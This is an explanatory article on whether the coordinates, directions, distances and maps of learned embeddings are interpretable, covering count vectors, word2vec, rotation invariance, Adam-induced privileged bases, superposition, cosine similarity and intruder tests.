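# Are Embeddings Readable? The Evidence on Coordinates, Directions and Maps in Generative AI

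## What an embedding is and what it is said to show

An embedding is a list of numbers, learned by a model, that represents a word, a text or an image. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, split their input into tokens (words or pieces of words), replace each token with its embedding, and do all further computation on these lists. According to Quanta Magazine's *How ‘Embeddings’ Encode What Words Mean*, each word's embedding has 4,096 numbers in Meta's Llama 3 and 12,288 in OpenAI's earlier GPT-3. Search engines and recommendation systems also use embeddings, mostly to find similar items.

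People who teach or sell the technology often add that embeddings make information easier to understand and visualize. That remark combines several claims. Separating them requires a few technical concepts, which are easiest to learn from an older kind of word vector that anyone can read.

### Counting neighbours

In the 1950s linguists such as Harris and Firth noticed that synonyms like "oculist" and "eye-doctor" tend to occur near the same words. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, turn that observation into numbers by counting. Take a word, look at the four words on either side of it wherever it occurs in a large body of text, and count how often each other word falls inside that window. Here are their Wikipedia counts for three words and three neighbours:

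| | pie | data | computer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cherry | 442 | 8 | 2 |
| digital | 5 | 1,683 | 1,670 |
| information | 5 | 3,982 | 3,325 |

Each row is a vector, a list of numbers in a fixed order. Each number is a coordinate, which papers often call a "dimension." Every coordinate here is labeled with a word, and its value is only the number of times that word appeared near the row's word. The vector for "cherry" starts with 442 because "pie" appeared near "cherry" 442 times.

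To compare two words, multiply their vectors position by position and add up the products. The result is the dot product, v · w. It favours frequent words, whose counts are large everywhere, so the usual score divides it by the lengths of the two vectors:

cos(v, w) = (v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + … + vₙwₙ) / (|v| |w|), where |v| = √(v₁² + v₂² + … + vₙ²)

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For "cherry" and "information" it is 40,716 / (442.1 × 5,187.7), or 0.018. For "digital" and "information" it is 0.996.

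Named coordinates also let us explain in English why two words score as similar. The dot product of "digital" and "information" is 12,254,481, of which the "data" coordinate contributes 55%, "computer" 45%, and "pie" only 25 units.

Real count vectors are far longer. In *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, Levy and Goldberg (2014) built them from Wikipedia for 189,533 words. They treated each position separately, so "pie" one place to the right is a different coordinate from "pie" two places to the left. This gives about four coordinates for every word in the vocabulary, or some 758,000. Each coordinate holds an association score, which measures how much more often a word and a context occur together than chance would predict. The median word had only 415 nonzero entries. Levy and Goldberg call these vectors "explicit" because each coordinate corresponds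 to one context.

### How the labels disappeared

In explicit vectors, "car" and "automobile" are separate coordinates, so nothing connects a word that often appears near "car" with one that often appears near "automobile". Representations of whole texts can have the same problem. Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, describe the "bag of words", a list of the words a text contains, as very transparent, but it cannot match a sentence to its paraphrase and does relatively poorly on standard benchmarks.

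The remedy was to learn short vectors by prediction. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, complained that many language systems treated words as "atomic units", mere entries in an index with no notion of likeness between them. Their methods became the software package word2vec. Jurafsky and Martin work through a refined version of one of them, skip-gram. Every word starts with random numbers, typically between 50 and 1,000 of them. (It has two such lists, in fact, one for its role as the central word and one for its role as a neighbour.) The program comes across "tablespoon of apricot jam", takes "apricot" and "jam" as a true pair, and draws random words such as "Tolstoy" and "matrix" to make false pairs. The model's probability that a pair is true is

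P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−c·w))

where w is the vector of the central word and c that of the candidate neighbour. Each training step shifts the numbers a little, so that the dot product of "apricot" with "jam" rises and its dot products with "Tolstoy" and "matrix" fall. Over a large body of text, words that keep the same company end up close together.

This procedure doesn't assign a meaning to any particular coordinate, such as position 17. Training depends only on the dot products between vectors, and rotating all the vectors together changes every coordinate but leaves the dot products the same.

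*GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) returned to co-occurrence counts, but the coordinates of its vectors still had no labels. It fitted short vectors so that, apart from some correction terms, the dot product of two words approximates the logarithm of the probability of finding one near the other. In a corpus of six billion tokens, "solid" is 8.9 times as likely near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" is 0.085 times as likely. "Water" (1.36) and "fashion" (0.96) hardly distinguish the two. Logarithms turn ratios into differences, so in a perfect fit the vector for "ice" minus the vector for "steam" would have a dot product of about 2.2 with "solid", −2.5 with "gas", 0.3 with "water" and almost nothing with "fashion". The difference between the two vectors represents the contrast between the substances, spread over all the coordinates. This is one reason to hope that learned vectors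 have meaning even if no single coordinate does.

The entries themselves look as one would expect. Boyd and Syed (2025), in *Embeddings*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, print the beginning of a 300-number GloVe vector for "lawyer": −0.061, 0.019, −0.068. They remark that the components of such embeddings "typically have no meaning". Yet the words nearest to "lawyer" in the same space are "attorney", "counsel", "prosecutor", "judge" and "businessman". (The neighbours of "happy" are less tidy: after "glad" and "pleased" come "really", "everyone" and "everybody".)

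So the compression lost the names of the coordinates but kept much of the information in the counts. Levy and Goldberg compared their explicit vectors with 600-number word2vec vectors on questions about word relations, and judged that the training preserves patterns already in the counts rather than discovering new ones. Engineers had good reason to accept this loss. According to Jurafsky and Martin, short dense vectors work better than long sparse ones in every language-processing task, though researchers only partly understand why.

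Word2vec gives a word one vector for all its uses, but a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, starts with one vector per token and revises it at each layer based on the surrounding tokens. Amazon Web Services' introduction *What are embeddings in machine learning?* gives the example of "play", for which the transformer BERT produces different embeddings in "I went to a play" and "I like to play". Any interpretation of a coordinate therefore has to hold across contexts as well as across words.

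### Inside the generator, or beside it

A generative model uses its own embeddings to produce the next token. A text embedding model is a separate model that turns a passage into one list of numbers for search or grouping, commonly by running the passage through its layers and averaging the resulting token vectors. People often use a text embedding model on text that another model wrote.

*Understanding generative AI content with embedding models* (Vargas, Cannon and colleagues, 2024) describes both uses. In one experiment, three language models answered questions from the website Stack Exchange, and a fourth, Mistral 7B, converted the answers into embeddings. Any pattern in these embeddings is a pattern in the answers as Mistral 7B represents them. It may reflect the three models' writing habits, but it doesn't show how those models computed their answers.

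A language model ordinarily turns tokens into embeddings using its own table of token vectors. The output of a separate embedding service goes to a search index or a chart. Popular accounts tend to blur this distinction. Microsoft's introduction for developers, for example, describes how a model turns incoming tokens into embeddings and passes them through its layers, then suggests a separate embedding service for the conversion.

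### What the introductions promise

Microsoft's page also gives a cautious version of the popular claim about coordinates, saying that each dimension corresponds to a feature or attribute "that might be comprehensible to humans". Cohere's *Visualizing Data*, a tutorial from a company that sells language models, goes further and calls each dimension "a certain universal characteristic of text", though it adds that this is according to how the model understands the text. AWS illustrates the idea with invented vectors for films and television programmes, in which the first number stands for genre: 1.2 for horror, 2.3 for comedy, and 1.8 for a horror-comedy. AWS also recommends two-dimensional views for understanding how items relate, and Barnard's *What is embedding?*, written for IBM, says that pictures made with the mapping method t-SNE give "insights into the relationships and clusters in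 the data".

An invented example is a reasonable way to explain vectors to beginners, the audience for these pages. Google's *Embeddings* also uses one, with axes for "sandwichness" and "dessertness", but it warns that the dimensions of real embeddings are "rarely as understandable" as those. The AWS example has no such warning, and the next number in each of its vectors is the year of release. Somebody chose those columns and filled them in by hand, which does not happen when a network learns an embedding.

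Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University and Google DeepMind, drew the same contrast in Quanta Magazine. A hand-made embedding resembles a game of 20 Questions, with "dog" scoring high on "furry" and low on "metallic". Pavlick said a learned embedding "seems to be a grab bag of stuff", since the network can develop whatever features are useful. This doubt concerns the individual entries and is compatible with the article's report that the embeddings for "dog" and "cat" are closer to each other than to the one for "chair".

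Cohere's evidence is a heat map in which three queries about ground transport in Boston have nearly the same pattern of colours. The coloured cells show ten new numbers that Cohere computed by compressing each embedding, and each number is a mixture of all the original coordinates. The heat map therefore supports the view that similar queries get similar vectors, but it has no bearing on whether any original coordinate is a characteristic of text, universal or otherwise.

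Researchers mostly make more careful claims. Vargas and colleagues say that principal component analysis of embeddings brings out differences "concordant with human-understandable explanations", a claim about mixtures of coordinates. As recently as November 2026, Oda, Chuang and colleagues wrote in *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* that ordinary text embeddings "remain difficult to interpret". They build a replacement in which, unlike in ordinary embeddings, each coordinate answers a yes-or-no question. For example, a sentence about a study of exercise and health becomes [1, 0, 1] because it is about health, is not about politics and describes research.

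### Directions and principal components

A direction is a weighted combination of coordinates, along which one can rank items. Given weights u, an item x gets the score

u · x = u₁x₁ + u₂x₂ + … + uₙxₙ

In the table of counts, the weights (1, 0, −1) subtract the "computer" count from the "pie" count. The results are 440 for "cherry", −1,665 for "digital" and −3,320 for "information", which form a crude scale from baking to computing. A single coordinate is the special case where one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, so a space may have meaningful directions even if none of its coordinates is meaningful. *Embedding Projector* (Smilkov, Reif and colleagues, 2016) describes a viewing tool built on that assumption. The user types two search terms, the program averages the vectors that match each term, and the difference between the two averages becomes an axis.

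Principal component analysis (PCA) finds directions without any search terms. It looks for the weights, of total length 1, along which the items spread out most:

choose u with |u| = 1 to maximise (1/N) Σ (u · (xᵢ − x̄))²

Here N is the number of items and x̄ is their average. The second component is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to the first, and so on. For example, the four items (2, 1), (1, 2), (−2, −1) and (−1, −2) have an average of zero and a variance of 2.5 in each coordinate. Along the diagonal u = (1/√2, 1/√2) the variance is 4.5, out of a total of 5, so keeping only each item's position along the diagonal preserves 90% of the variation. But (2, 1) and (1, 2) both have position 2.12, so this number can't distinguish them.

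PCA finds the directions along which embeddings vary most, but these may not correspond to anything a person would name. They also depend on which items are included. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026) reports that paintings by people and by AI separate along the main components of their embeddings in CLIP, a model that places images and texts in one space. The paper stresses that these components are specific to its own collection of pictures and are not general to CLIP's space.

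### Four claims to test

Smilkov and colleagues asked engineers and researchers at Google what they wanted from embeddings. The interviewees repeatedly said they wanted to inspect a point's neighbours, see clusters and overall shape, and find meaningful directions. Reading single coordinates was not among these recurring requests. The popular claim covers all of this, and it divides into four statements that can each be true or false independently.

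1. Single coordinates have a meaning that people can name. The test is to show people the words that score highest on one coordinate and see whether they can tell what the words share, or pick out a word that does not belong.

2. Some directions have such a meaning. Here a ranking along the direction should agree with human ratings of the property, for words that played no part in finding it. If the direction lies inside a generative model, pushing the model's vectors along it should change the output in the expected way.

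3. Distances match human judgements of relatedness. Boyd and Syed point out that closeness of vectors is a calculation while similarity of objects is a human judgement, so the test needs both. The dataset SimLex-999, for instance, has people's similarity scores from 0 to 10: "vanish" and "disappear" get 9.8, "hole" and "agreement" 0.3. The question put to people has to be precise, because "coffee" and "cup" are closely related without being similar.

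4. A two-dimensional map shows these relations. *Embedding Atlas* (2025), a tool for drawing such maps, displays 196,630 wine reviews as points on a screen. The evidence that matters is how many of a review's nearest neighbours in the full embedding are still its neighbours on the map, and whether people who use the map draw correct conclusions from it.

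## What the mathematics says about axes, angles and distances

Training an embedding means lowering the loss, which measures how bad the model's predictions are. Two sets of embeddings that give the same predictions have the same loss, so lowering the loss doesn't determine which set training produces. We can therefore learn something about coordinates before looking at them, by working out how much they can change without changing any prediction. The coordinates of word vectors can change completely, and to a surprising extent so can those of whole language models.

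### Turning the axes

Skip-gram, the word2vec method, learns two sets of vectors, one for central words and one for their neighbours. If the central-word vectors are the rows of a table U and the neighbour vectors are the rows of a table V, then UVᵀ contains the dot product of every central-word vector with every neighbour vector, where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. Training uses the vectors only through these dot products.

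Now take an orthogonal matrix Q, a square table of numbers for which QQᵀ = I, the identity matrix, which leaves every vector alone. Multiplying vectors by Q rotates them (or reflects them, which makes no difference here). If we rotate both tables, then

(UQ)(VQ)ᵀ = UQQᵀVᵀ = UVᵀ

Every dot product survives, and so do the predictions and the loss.

Two coordinates are enough to see what this does to meaning. Suppose a model describes animals by size and danger, with (1, 0) for "cow" and (0.8, 0.6) for "bear". Both vectors have length 1, and their dot product is 0.8. A rotation by 45 degrees turns (x, y) into ((x − y)/√2, (x + y)/√2):

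| | size | danger | new first coordinate | new second coordinate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cow | 1 | 0 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| bear | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.141 | 0.990 |

The dot product is still 0.8, but the labels "size" and "danger" no longer describe the coordinates. The new first coordinate is size minus danger, divided by √2, which English has no word for. Adding the two new coordinates and dividing by √2 recovers size, 1 for the cow and 0.8 for the bear, so size is now a direction rather than a coordinate. The rotation argument therefore counts against the claim that single coordinates have meanings, but not against the claim that directions do.

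This shows only that readable axes have no advantage in the loss. How likely they are depends on how the training proceeds. Plain gradient descent moves all the parameters a small step down the slope of the loss, and Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, prove that it follows rotations. Write z for the parameters, R for a rotation, η for the step size and ∇f for the slope. Rotating the problem rotates the slope with it, so the step from the rotated starting point is

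Rz − ηR∇f(z) = R(z − η∇f(z))

which is the original step, rotated. If the starting numbers come from a bell curve, which has no favoured direction in space, every orientation of the finished embeddings is as likely as any other. Readable axes would then be a piece of luck, and in hundreds of dimensions a very unlikely one.

According to *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023), a feature (a property a person can name) that points in a random direction should contribute about 1/√d of its magnitude to each of d coordinates. For Llama 3, with 4,096 coordinates, that is 1/64. Based on a similar proof, *Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints* (2026) recommends interpreting structural relationships among embeddings rather than the values of their coordinates.

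### Rotating a whole language model

The argument carries over to transformers, although they do much more than take dot products. A transformer's layers pass information through the residual stream, a running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves that one can rotate this stream throughout the network without changing what the network computes.

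The construction starts by multiplying the table of token embeddings by Q, so that every token enters the stream rotated. Qᵀ goes in front of every matrix that reads from the stream, including the output matrix, to undo the rotation before that matrix is applied. Q goes after every matrix that writes to the stream, so that each layer's contribution is rotated too. Between layers the vector passes through a normalisation step. In many models this is RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates. Rotations don't change lengths, so the result is the same whether the rotation comes before or after this step.

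Elhage and colleagues multiplied the matrices of a 200-million-parameter transformer by a random rotation and measured its loss again. They report that the loss, originally about 3.02 nats, rose on average by much less than it differs between training runs with different random seeds. Computer rounding accounts for the increase. Engineers now rotate models routinely. *QuaRot* (2024) does it to prepare language models for compression to four-bit numbers. Ashkboos and colleagues rotate the stream so that its principal components replace its original axes, then delete the components along which it varies least. This removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama 2 70B while keeping 99% of its performance on tasks it had not been tuned for.

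The normalisation step usually includes gains, which are learned multipliers, one for each coordinate. A gain of 3 on the first coordinate triples an animal's size in the original axes but triples a mixture of size and danger in the rotated ones, so rotating a model with its gains in place generally changes its output. Folding the gains into the next matrix before rotating avoids this problem, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

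LayerNorm, an older normalisation step, also subtracts the average of the coordinates from each of them. This turns the cow's (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5) but the rotated cow's (0.707, 0.707) into (0, 0), because the subtraction removes whatever lies along the direction in which all coordinates are equal. Ashkboos and colleagues avoid this problem too, by moving the subtraction and the gains into the neighbouring matrices before rotating. Even without that change, the effect may be small. Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026), in *ARO*, rotated a small transformer of about a million parameters and measured how much its next-token predictions changed. The predictions changed very little with LayerNorm and essentially not at all with RMSNorm. They changed far more when each matrix was given its own random rotation instead of a shared one. However, the network had random weights, so the size of LayerNorm's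 effect could differ in a trained model.

The argument also applies to text embedding models that average such vectors. Applying the same rotation to all of an embedding service's outputs leaves every search result unchanged, even though it can change every coordinate.

### Where the axes do matter

The freedom to rotate the axes does not extend to neurons. A neuron is one hidden unit in a transformer's feed-forward layer, and its value has passed through a nonlinear function that acts on each coordinate separately. The simplest such function replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (1.414, 0), which the function leaves unchanged, so rotating back returns (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Rotating the axes therefore changes the function the network computes. The neurons can still be renumbered, which only changes which column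 each value is in.

A privileged basis is a set of axes that a network's construction singles out. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tested whether the nonlinear function causes the special status of the usual axes. It replaced that function with others that act along different axes, and the network's activations then clustered only around those axes. *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025) also found that representations clustered around the directions the function distinguished. This gives a theoretical reason to expect more structure in neurons than in coordinates of the residual stream, but only experiments that read neurons or switch them off can show whether a person could name that structure.

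The residual stream has no such function acting on it directly, yet some of its coordinates do stand out in trained models. The researcher Tim Dettmers found coordinates in large transformers with values up to 20 times larger than any other. In a stream of 1,280 coordinates, Elhage and colleagues counted between 20 and 60 in a typical layer that at some point exceeded 6 in absolute value. They also measured kurtosis, which is large when a few values are extreme:

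kurtosis = average of (x − μ)⁴ / (average of (x − μ)²)²

Here x runs over the coordinates of one vector and μ is their mean. If features lay in random directions, this would be about 3, the value for a bell curve. The actual vectors scored far higher, but after a random rotation they scored almost exactly 3.

Elhage and colleagues tested several possible causes of the outliers. When they removed LayerNorm's dependence on axes, the outliers remained. The rotation experiment described above ruled out rounding in the model's ordinary operation. They then trained a model with a different fixed rotation at every point where a layer reads from or writes to the stream. It learned as well as the ordinary model, and the kurtosis of its stream was about 3, so a transformer evidently doesn't need special coordinates to work. This left Adam, the usual training algorithm for language models, as the most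 likely cause, although the evidence was not conclusive.

### How Adam favours an axis

Adam keeps a running average m of each parameter's slope and another, v, of its square, and moves the parameter by

step = η × m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. (The averages include a correction for their start at zero.) On the first step, m/√v is therefore just +1 or −1. If the slope is (1, 0.1), gradient descent moves ten times as far along the first axis as along the second. Adam moves equally far along both, by (η, η). In axes rotated by 45 degrees the same slope reads (0.636, 0.778), and Adam again moves equally along both of the axes it has been given. Translated back, that is a step of (1.414η, 0). (All these steps go downhill; I have left out the minus sign.) The same problem, written in other axes, has produced a different step.

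Two experiments confirm that this matters in practice. In *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus trained the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories, once with Adam and once with gradient descent. The model's excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with gradient descent, although gradient descent took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) found a kurtosis of 140 in GPT-2 models trained with Adam and about 3 in those trained with gradient descent. They then built a version of Adam that rotates the slopes before processing them, and the outliers disappeared with no loss of performance.

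*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, August 2026) treats the effect more generally. It starts from the rotation argument, written in terms of the loss L as L(U, V) = L(UQ, VQ), and sorts training algorithms by whether their steps rotate along with the tables. The steps of gradient descent do, as do those of "scalar-Adam", which uses one shared scale for all coordinates. The steps of Adam and four other algorithms that process coordinates separately do not.

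Singh had nine algorithms reconstruct a hidden 40 × 40 table from so few measurements that many different tables fitted them perfectly. The four algorithms that respect rotation all came closer to the hidden table than the five that don't. Their worst run had an error of 0.313, and the best run of the other five had an error of 0.337. Adam's error was 0.570 and scalar-Adam's was 0.201. Singh attributes only about 30% of the gap between these two to the broken symmetry, because a variant of Adam that respects rotation but still uses a separate scale for each row had an error of 0.461.

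An attention head, the part of a transformer that scores how relevant one token is to another, uses its "query" and "key" matrices only through their product, so rotating both together doesn't change what the head computes. In a second test, Singh made two copies of a small transformer that differed only by such rotations and trained them on the same data in the same order to do addition modulo 47. Under Adam, the copies diverged at the first step, by four orders of magnitude more than copies that differed by a tiny random disturbance. By the end of training, the difference between their query-key products was 56% as large as the product itself. Under gradient descent and scalar-Adam, the copies stayed equivalent apart from rounding noise. The choice of axes for the initial weights can therefore influence which solution Adam finds.

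This doesn't imply that the axes mean anything. Singh did not examine whether any coordinate matched a nameable property, and Adam's formula contains only the recent slopes of each parameter. According to Kaul and colleagues, the same outlier coordinates are large whatever the input, which led them to suggest that these coordinates are by-products of the training algorithm and represent no meaningful feature of the text. Coordinates that are large for every sentence are little help in telling a sentence about cows from one about bears.

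Adam trains faster in the standard axes than in randomly rotated ones, but the standard axes are not the fastest available. Maes and colleagues found that a random rotation of all the parameters slowed Adam's training by 16% for GPT-2 and by 96% for an image transformer. They also found rotations, calculated from the gradients, in which GPT-2 trained faster than in the standard axes. These experiments rotated the network's parameters, which is a different operation from rotating its embeddings.

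### More features than coordinates

The worst obstacle to readable axes so far has been rotation, which can in principle be undone. Superposition, where a model stores more features than it has coordinates by using directions that overlap slightly, is harder to overcome.

Two coordinates can represent three features as long as few are present at once. If the features' directions are unit vectors 120 degrees apart, the dot product of any two is −0.5. When only feature A is present, with strength 1, the scores along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and replacing negative scores with zero gives the correct strengths. When A and B are both present at strength 1, each scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and C scores −1, so the same method identifies the correct two features but halves their strengths. When all three are present at strength 1, the vectors cancel and every score is zero.

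The dot product of two random directions of length 1 is typically large in a plane, but it shrinks as coordinates are added. If we rotate the axes in d dimensions so that one direction lies along the first axis, the dot product is the first coordinate of the other. The squares of that direction's d coordinates add up to 1 and are equal on average, so each averages 1/d, and the typical size of the dot product is 1/√d. With 600 coordinates, as in Levy and Goldberg's word2vec vectors, that is 0.04, which puts the two directions within about two and a half degrees of perpendicular.

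How many such directions fit? Only 600 can be exactly perpendicular. For nearly perpendicular ones, a standard bound says that the chance of two random directions having a dot product beyond ±t is at most 2e^(−dt²/2). Among N directions there are fewer than N²/2 pairs, so the chance that any pair at all exceeds the limit is below N²e^(−dt²/2). As long as

N ≤ e^(dt²/4)

that chance is less than 1, and an arrangement with no offending pair must exist. Allow overlaps of up to 0.3, which means angles of at least 72 degrees. The formula then guarantees room for about 850 directions in 300 coordinates and about 729,000 in 600. Doubling the number of coordinates squares the number of directions.

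Superposition makes readings noisy. If k other features are present at strength 1, in random directions, a reading in d coordinates will typically be off by √(k/d). With 600 coordinates, that error is 0.13 for ten features and 0.41 for a hundred. Superposition is therefore attractive only if most features are absent most of the time, which Elhage and colleagues describe as a common intuition about language. This is plausible, since most sentences cover only a few topics.

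If a model stores 5,000 features in 600 coordinates, at most 600 of them can lie along an axis, and each of the others must be spread across two or more coordinates. No rotation can give every feature its own coordinate. The features may still be readable as directions, with some crosstalk. Sparse autoencoders try to separate them by rewriting an embedding as a much longer list with only a few active entries. The calculation proves that a model has room to store features this way, but not that any particular model does. It also explains why flattening embeddings onto a plane is risky, since a plane has only two perpendicular directions.

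### When cosine similarity is arbitrary

Rotations preserve angles, so nothing up to this point threatens cosine similarity. But a model that uses its vectors only through UVᵀ allows more than rotations. For any invertible matrix C, that is, any whose effect another matrix C⁻¹ can undo,

(UC)(C⁻¹Vᵀ) = UVᵀ

Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019) point out in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* that this applies to word2vec, GloVe and latent semantic analysis, an older method that factors a table of counts. *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) confirms it for skip-gram. For 300-number vectors, C has 90,000 entries, and one can choose them almost freely. Rotations account for 44,850 of these degrees of freedom, and uniform scaling accounts for one more. By Carrington and colleagues' count, the remaining 45,149 change cosine similarities.

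Stretching one coordinate is the easiest case. Return to the cow and the bear in their original axes, and multiply danger by 10 in the central-word table while dividing it by 10 in the neighbour table. A neighbour vector of (0.5, 0.5) had a dot product of 0.7 with the bear. It becomes (0.5, 0.05), the bear becomes (0.8, 6), and the dot product is still 0.7. The cosine between the two animals is another matter:

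| Change to the danger coordinate | cow | bear | cosine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.80 |
| multiplied by 10 | (1, 0) | (0.8, 6) | 0.13 |
| divided by 10 | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.06) | 0.997 |

All three models make identical predictions, and they disagree about whether a cow is like a bear.

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, worked out the consequences for recommender systems, where the tables contain users and items such as films. Three of the ingredients need names. X records which users consumed which items, the rows of B are the item embeddings, and the rows of XA are the user embeddings. Training makes XABᵀ resemble X, with a penalty of strength λ to keep the numbers small. The penalty can apply to the product of the tables:

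‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²

or to users and items separately:

‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. With the penalty on the product, one can stretch any coordinate of A and shrink the same coordinate of B at no cost. When there are as many coordinates as items, one permissible stretch makes the cosine between every pair of different items exactly zero, so that each item resembles only itself. The authors call this "quite a bizarre result", and the model's recommendations are the same as under any other stretch. They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known groups, using 50 coordinates. Different choices of scale, none of them extreme, gave very different pictures of which items were alike.

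Separate penalties remove this freedom. Stretching a coordinate of the item table now raises one penalty and lowers the other, and their sum is smallest at a single scale. The solution is therefore unique except for rotations, which don't change cosines. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these cosines are the best measure of similarity. They also cite earlier work in which the penalty on the product gave more accurate predictions, so using separate penalties may reduce accuracy.

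Another way out is to train on cosines in the first place. Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts the result of Steck and colleagues but objects to a general warning against cosine similarity. CLIP and many text embedding models scale their vectors to length 1 during training, and stretching a coordinate would generally spoil those lengths. For vectors of length 1 there is also no conflict between angle and distance, because

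|x − y|² = 2(1 − cos(x, y))

and both therefore rank neighbours in the same order. Scaling the vectors after training does not help. Cosine similarity already divides by length, and by then the stretch has changed the angles.

Bouhsine's proof has a gap. The two items (0.707, 0.707) and (0.707, −0.707) are at right angles. Multiplying their first coordinates by √1.5 and their second by √0.5 gives (0.866, 0.5) and (0.866, −0.5). Both still have length 1, but their cosine has gone from 0 to 0.5. The gap matters little in practice. Adding a third item at (1, 0) is enough to rule out that stretch, and a real collection contains thousands of items pointing in many directions, so the defence holds for the models it was meant for.

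Word2vec trains on plain dot products, so its loss permits countless sets of cosines. Its cosines still give sensible neighbours, and the training procedure may partly explain why. Singh notes a known result that gradient descent with very small steps conserves the difference UᵀU − VᵀV. If both tables, U and V, start near zero, that difference stays near zero, so one table cannot stretch while the other shrinks. Training therefore settles on one of the permitted sets of cosines. From this kind of dependence, Carrington and colleagues conclude that one set of word vectors may beat another on a word-similarity test because of an arbitrary choice among equally good solutions.

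Unique cosines can still be uninformative. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have nothing in common, and their cosine is 0. If we add a third coordinate of 10 to both, their cosine rises to 0.99. An outlier coordinate like those the Adam optimizer produces could have the same effect on real embeddings. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) addresses anisotropy in general, meaning an uneven spread of vectors across directions, and proposes a check for whether cosine similarity is reliable for a given model. Steck and colleagues' proofs cover only linear models, but they expect similar problems with cosine similarity in deep networks, where several kinds of penalty act on different layers.

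### What theory cannot settle

All of these arguments concern what training guarantees. The loss is equally low for readable and unreadable axes, so it doesn't prevent readable ones. Superposition means that not every feature can have its own coordinate, but a few hundred important ones still could. Adam does favour the axes it works in, so features might align with them. Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that some learned features align with the outlier coordinates, which would count against the view that those coordinates are meaningless by-products.

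There are also signs that interpretable axes exist even when training did not align the coordinates with them. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2024) applied independent component analysis, which looks for axes along which the values are as statistically independent as possible. On the new axes most values were close to zero, which made each axis easier to interpret. The cosine of two embeddings is then a sum of contributions from each axis, like the dot product of two count vectors. Symmetry arguments cannot establish whether a model's original coordinates are ever that easy to interpret.

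## Asking people and models to name a coordinate

To find out whether a coordinate has a meaning, researchers can list the words with the highest values on it and look for what they share. People can find a theme in almost any list, though, so researchers prefer a test with a right answer.

### The intruder test

Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, devised a test for topic models, programs that find recurring themes in a collection of documents. A topic gives every word a probability, so it ranks the whole vocabulary, as a coordinate does. For each question, they took a topic's five most probable words and added a sixth, the intruder. They chose an intruder that was improbable in that topic but probable in another, so that judges wouldn't pick it out merely for being rare. They then shuffled the six words and asked judges which one didn't belong.

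Most people pick "apple" as the intruder in "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow". In "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire", they have to guess, with a one-in-six (17%) chance of being right. Several later experiments use four top words and an intruder, which raises that chance to 20%. The topic's score is the share of judges who find the intruder. Chang and colleagues gave each question to eight paid online workers.

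A low score doesn't always mean that a topic has no theme. One topic's top words were "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". The topic was plainly about politics apart from "taxis", which seven of the eight judges chose as the intruder. Because "taxis" was one of the topic's own words, at most one judge can have found the real intruder, and the topic got a low score.

To test an embedding, one replaces the topic's probabilities with the values on one coordinate. The rest of the procedure stays the same.

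### Sparse word vectors, 2012 to 2023

The first embeddings to go through this test are now history. They gave each word one fixed vector, and no transformer was involved.

Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell (2012), in *Learning Effective and Interpretable Semantic Models using Non-Negative Sparse Embedding*, compressed co-occurrence counts from web text with singular value decomposition (SVD), a close relative of PCA. The nearest neighbours of "pear" in the resulting space were "mango", "plum", "cranberry", "blueberry" and "melon". But on the coordinate where "pear" had its largest value, the top words were "action", "records", "government", "record" and "search".

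People describe things differently. Asked for the properties of a concrete object, they give some ten to twenty, and nobody bothers to mention that a dog has no wheels. Murphy and colleagues wanted vectors of this kind, with a few positive entries and zeros everywhere else. They searched for new vectors aᵢ and a table D that minimise

Σ |xᵢ − aᵢD|² + λ Σ (aᵢ₁ + aᵢ₂ + … + aᵢₖ), with every aᵢⱼ ≥ 0

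where xᵢ is the original vector of word i. The first term preserves the information in the original vectors, and the second puts a price on every entry that isn't zero.

That penalty removes the freedom to rotate the axes. The vector (1, 0) has a penalty of 1. Rotating it by 45 degrees gives (0.707, 0.707), which has the same length but a penalty of 1.414. The method therefore favors axes on which each word needs few nonzero entries. The average word used about 29 of the 300 coordinates.

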